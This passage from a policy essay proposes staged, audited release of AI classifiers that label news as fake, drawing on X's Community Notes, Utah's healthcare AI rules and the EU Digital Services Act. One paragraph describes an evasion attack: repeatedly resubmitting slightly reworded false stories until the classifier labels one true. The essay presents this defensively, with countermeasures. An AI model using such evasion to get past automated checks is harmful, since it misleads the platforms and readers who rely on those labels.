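rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

where *μ* is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be, and *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. What remains, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and in the published design it has to reach about 0.40.

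Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, *μ* is 0.2 and all raters are equally generous. If everyone gives a note 1, its *i*ₙ is about 0.8 and X displays it. If one side gives it 1 and the other gives it 0, viewpoint explains the difference, so *i*ₙ is only about 0.3 and X doesn't display the note.

Requiring agreement between raters on both sides makes it hard for one political side to impose a label, but it also hides most notes. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% never reached the public. The requirement also tests for agreement rather than truth. Raters on both sides might find a note about the hospital's denial helpful even if none of them knows what was in the drug.

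X has let AI programs propose notes since July 2025. In early 2026 it began testing notes that an AI system drafts and contributors then rate and improve. People still decide which notes appear, just as physicians make the decisions in Nolla's first stage, though X's volunteers don't need any expertise and aren't responsible for the result. When users ask Grok to check a post, its answers appear without anyone approving them first.

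Platforms publish some information about their mistakes, but rarely what an editor or a reader would need. X releases its notes, ratings and code, so outsiders can study the programme in detail, but it doesn't publish an error rate. Meta reported that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025. Those figures cover removals of every kind, but not labels or demotion.

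The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms have considerable freedom to choose how they measure these, so a company could count only successful complaints as errors.

### A staged release for a news classifier

A platform could release a classifier in stages, as Utah does with prescribing. No regulator or industry body has adopted such a scheme for news. The table applies the clinical model to labelling news, and its limits are only examples.

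| Stage | Evidence needed to go on | What should stop it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Scores that match the real share of fakes, in every main subject and language | One group of publishers has more than twice another's false positive rate | A company team with no responsibility for advertising or growth |
| Advice to fact-checkers only | Fact-checkers find more harmful falsehoods per hour than with the old queue | They accept more than one in ten deliberately wrong scores | The fact-checking organisations |
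| Warnings with human approval | At most 4 wrong warnings in 1,000, according to people who didn't approve them | A warning on an accurate report that people needed for their safety | An outside panel that the company can't overrule |
| Limited automatic warnings | The same error rate, in a fresh sample every month | The same event, or an unexplained jump in warnings | The panel, though any engineer on duty can switch the system off |

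Before the first stage, the developers should list what could go wrong, as manufacturers of medical devices have to. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (Yajima, Oka and Okubo, 2026) identifies 32 risks and traces each from a cause, through a hazardous situation, to a harm. For example, a model may generate a made-up fact, the system may then label a false post as true, and a user who trusts the label may spread the post.

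Ordinary testing can easily miss one risk of systems that label news as fake. A fabricator can repeatedly submit a false story, changing a few words each time, until the system labels it true, and then advertise that label. If the system wrongly approves 1% of the versions, and its errors are independent, the fabricator has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts. A platform should therefore limit repeated submissions and test whether small changes in wording alter the label.

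Yajima and colleagues started from an existing list of the risks of generative AI but left out surveillance and censorship because they didn't think these applied to fact-checking systems. This is understandable for a tool that only answers a user's question, but it omits one of the most serious risks when a platform uses the answers to demote posts.

The silent run needs a surprisingly large sample. If 1% of articles are fake, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 100 fakes, or an average of five for each of 20 languages. As in Utah's revised rule for drugs, the platform should require enough cases in each category. To get them, it should check extra high-scoring articles and correct for this oversampling in its calculations. The classifier shouldn't move past the silent run in any language until there is enough evidence for that language.

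In the second stage, fact-checkers see the classifier's advice but readers don't. Current systems can already be very useful here. Mike Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checking tools for eight years, describes in *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026) how he left an AI agent to check 82 photographs from X overnight. One supposedly showed the young Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez buying a video game in 2004. The agent noticed Xbox copies of the game on a shelf behind them, although the Xbox version didn't go on sale until months later. A fact-checker can confirm this in a minute. Caulfield says the results still need human validation and gives no error rate, so a platform would have to measure one. It should randomly assign fact-checkers to the new tool or the old queue and compare what they find.

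The third stage is the closest to Nolla's first. Two fact-checkers approve each warning before it appears, and others later recheck the warnings without knowing the classifier's scores. The limit of 4 mistakes in 1,000 is stricter than it looks, because samples vary by chance. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample would meet the limit only about 3% of the time. Finding 1,000 fake articles to label would cost about $310,000, at the earlier estimate of $310 each.

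Few classifiers would reach the fourth stage for new articles. Even at the higher threshold in the earlier example, about one warning in seven would be wrong. The platform could probably automate only warnings on close copies of posts that people had already checked. It should test the matching software first, given the labels put on genuine photographs of the Kyiv fire.

The system would also need its own rules against acting alone on the first report of an event, on accusations against the platform itself, or on stories in which a wrong label could endanger someone. The story about the contaminated drug meets at least two of these conditions, so it would always go to a person.

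A sudden surge in activity is also a poor reason for automatic action, because real events cause surges too. Hutchinson reports that Meta's systems took the No Kings account offline in response to such a surge, and that people then suspected the company of giving in to political pressure.

Monitoring has to continue for as long as the system runs. A 10% sample would catch a common fault quickly but could miss a rare one. If a fault produced 20 wrong warnings in a month, the sample would have a 12% chance of containing none of them. For this reason, Nolla's physicians also review every reported side effect, and a platform should examine every appeal as well as its sample.

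The platform also needs to decide in advance how to withdraw the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* requires applicants to describe how they will return to an earlier phase if performance declines. For news, that would mean going back to human approval and rechecking the warnings already on posts.

### Speed, evasion and state power

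Trials are possible even though news moves fast, because they test the system before a story breaks rather than testing each story. A new kind of event, such as a pandemic, is harder to handle because the earlier evidence may not hold. One of the models that Horne, Nevo and Smith tested judged CNN very differently once the topic changed. Returning to human approval would protect genuine reports, but the platform would then label fewer false ones just when people most needed help.

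During an emergency, the FDA can authorise a drug or test on weaker evidence than usual, because people may die waiting for more. A platform could make the same argument for labelling news quickly, but experts are also most likely to be wrong early in an emergency, as they were about face masks. Urgency is therefore a good reason to label a story "unconfirmed", but not to label it "false".

Fabricators also adapt, so a test that a classifier passed in January may be poor evidence of how well it works in June. Medicine has a similar problem with bacteria, which evolve resistance to antibiotics, so laboratories keep testing which drugs still work. A platform likewise has to repeat its tests, preferably with people paid to try to fool the system. Unlike bacteria, fabricators can learn from published test results, which is another reason to show some details only to auditors. Permission should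 also expire. In Utah, an initial agreement lasts at most 12 months, and the state can extend it only twice.

The most serious objection is to giving the state Utah's role. An agency that approved truth classifiers would have to decide which labels counted as correct. A government that disliked the hospital story could then avoid censoring it directly and approve only systems that labelled stories fake when officials denied them. Medical regulators also answer to politicians, but patients' outcomes are harder to dispute than the accuracy of a news report.

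American courts would also probably strike down compulsory approval, because *Moody v. NetChoice* protects platforms' editorial choices. Even requiring disclosure can be difficult. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't make platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as disinformation. A state can more safely require fair procedures, such as notice and appeal, than set a standard of truth.

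### Independent audit and uses without a verdict

An independent audit could provide some of the benefits of approval without giving the state control over labels. The auditor would take a random sample of decisions, including articles that the classifier passed, and have fact-checkers with different political views judge them without seeing the classifier's scores. The auditor would then publish the error rates for each subject, language and kind of publisher. Nobody would need the auditor's permission to run a classifier, but advertisers, publishers and users could see how often each platform was wrong.

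The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The audits check whether a platform has met its duties under the act, so a platform can pass without anyone measuring how often it mislabels news. The platform also chooses its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. That incentive would be weaker if all platforms paid into a shared fund and an outside body assigned the auditors.

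Outside researchers can also check a system if they can get the data. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to some of it, but companies don't always cooperate. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

A platform can avoid much of the need for approval by using classifiers for tasks that don't require a verdict. Classifiers can find claims that seem worth checking, group copies of the same story, or collect relevant documents for a fact-checker. A mistake then wastes some of the fact-checker's time but doesn't mislabel anyone's article.

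The tool still has to rank claims for checking, and likely harm is a better guide than popularity alone. In *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, Full Fact applied a model of harm to 112 items made or altered with AI. It judged that 46 of them, or 41%, had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, such as violence or financial loss, and that the other 66 had little or none. A fact-checker would use her time much better by starting with those 46 than by working through the list in order. The items weren't a random sample, so the 41% can't be applied to misinformation in general.

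To avoid always neglecting the same communities' rumours, the platform could fill part of the queue at random and let local groups nominate claims.

For the hospital story, a tool of this kind would detect that a small website had made a serious claim about a drug, find the manufacturer's batch records and the hospital's statement, and send them to a fact-checker who knows the area. The fact-checker could then phone the coroner while the story stayed available to the townspeople.
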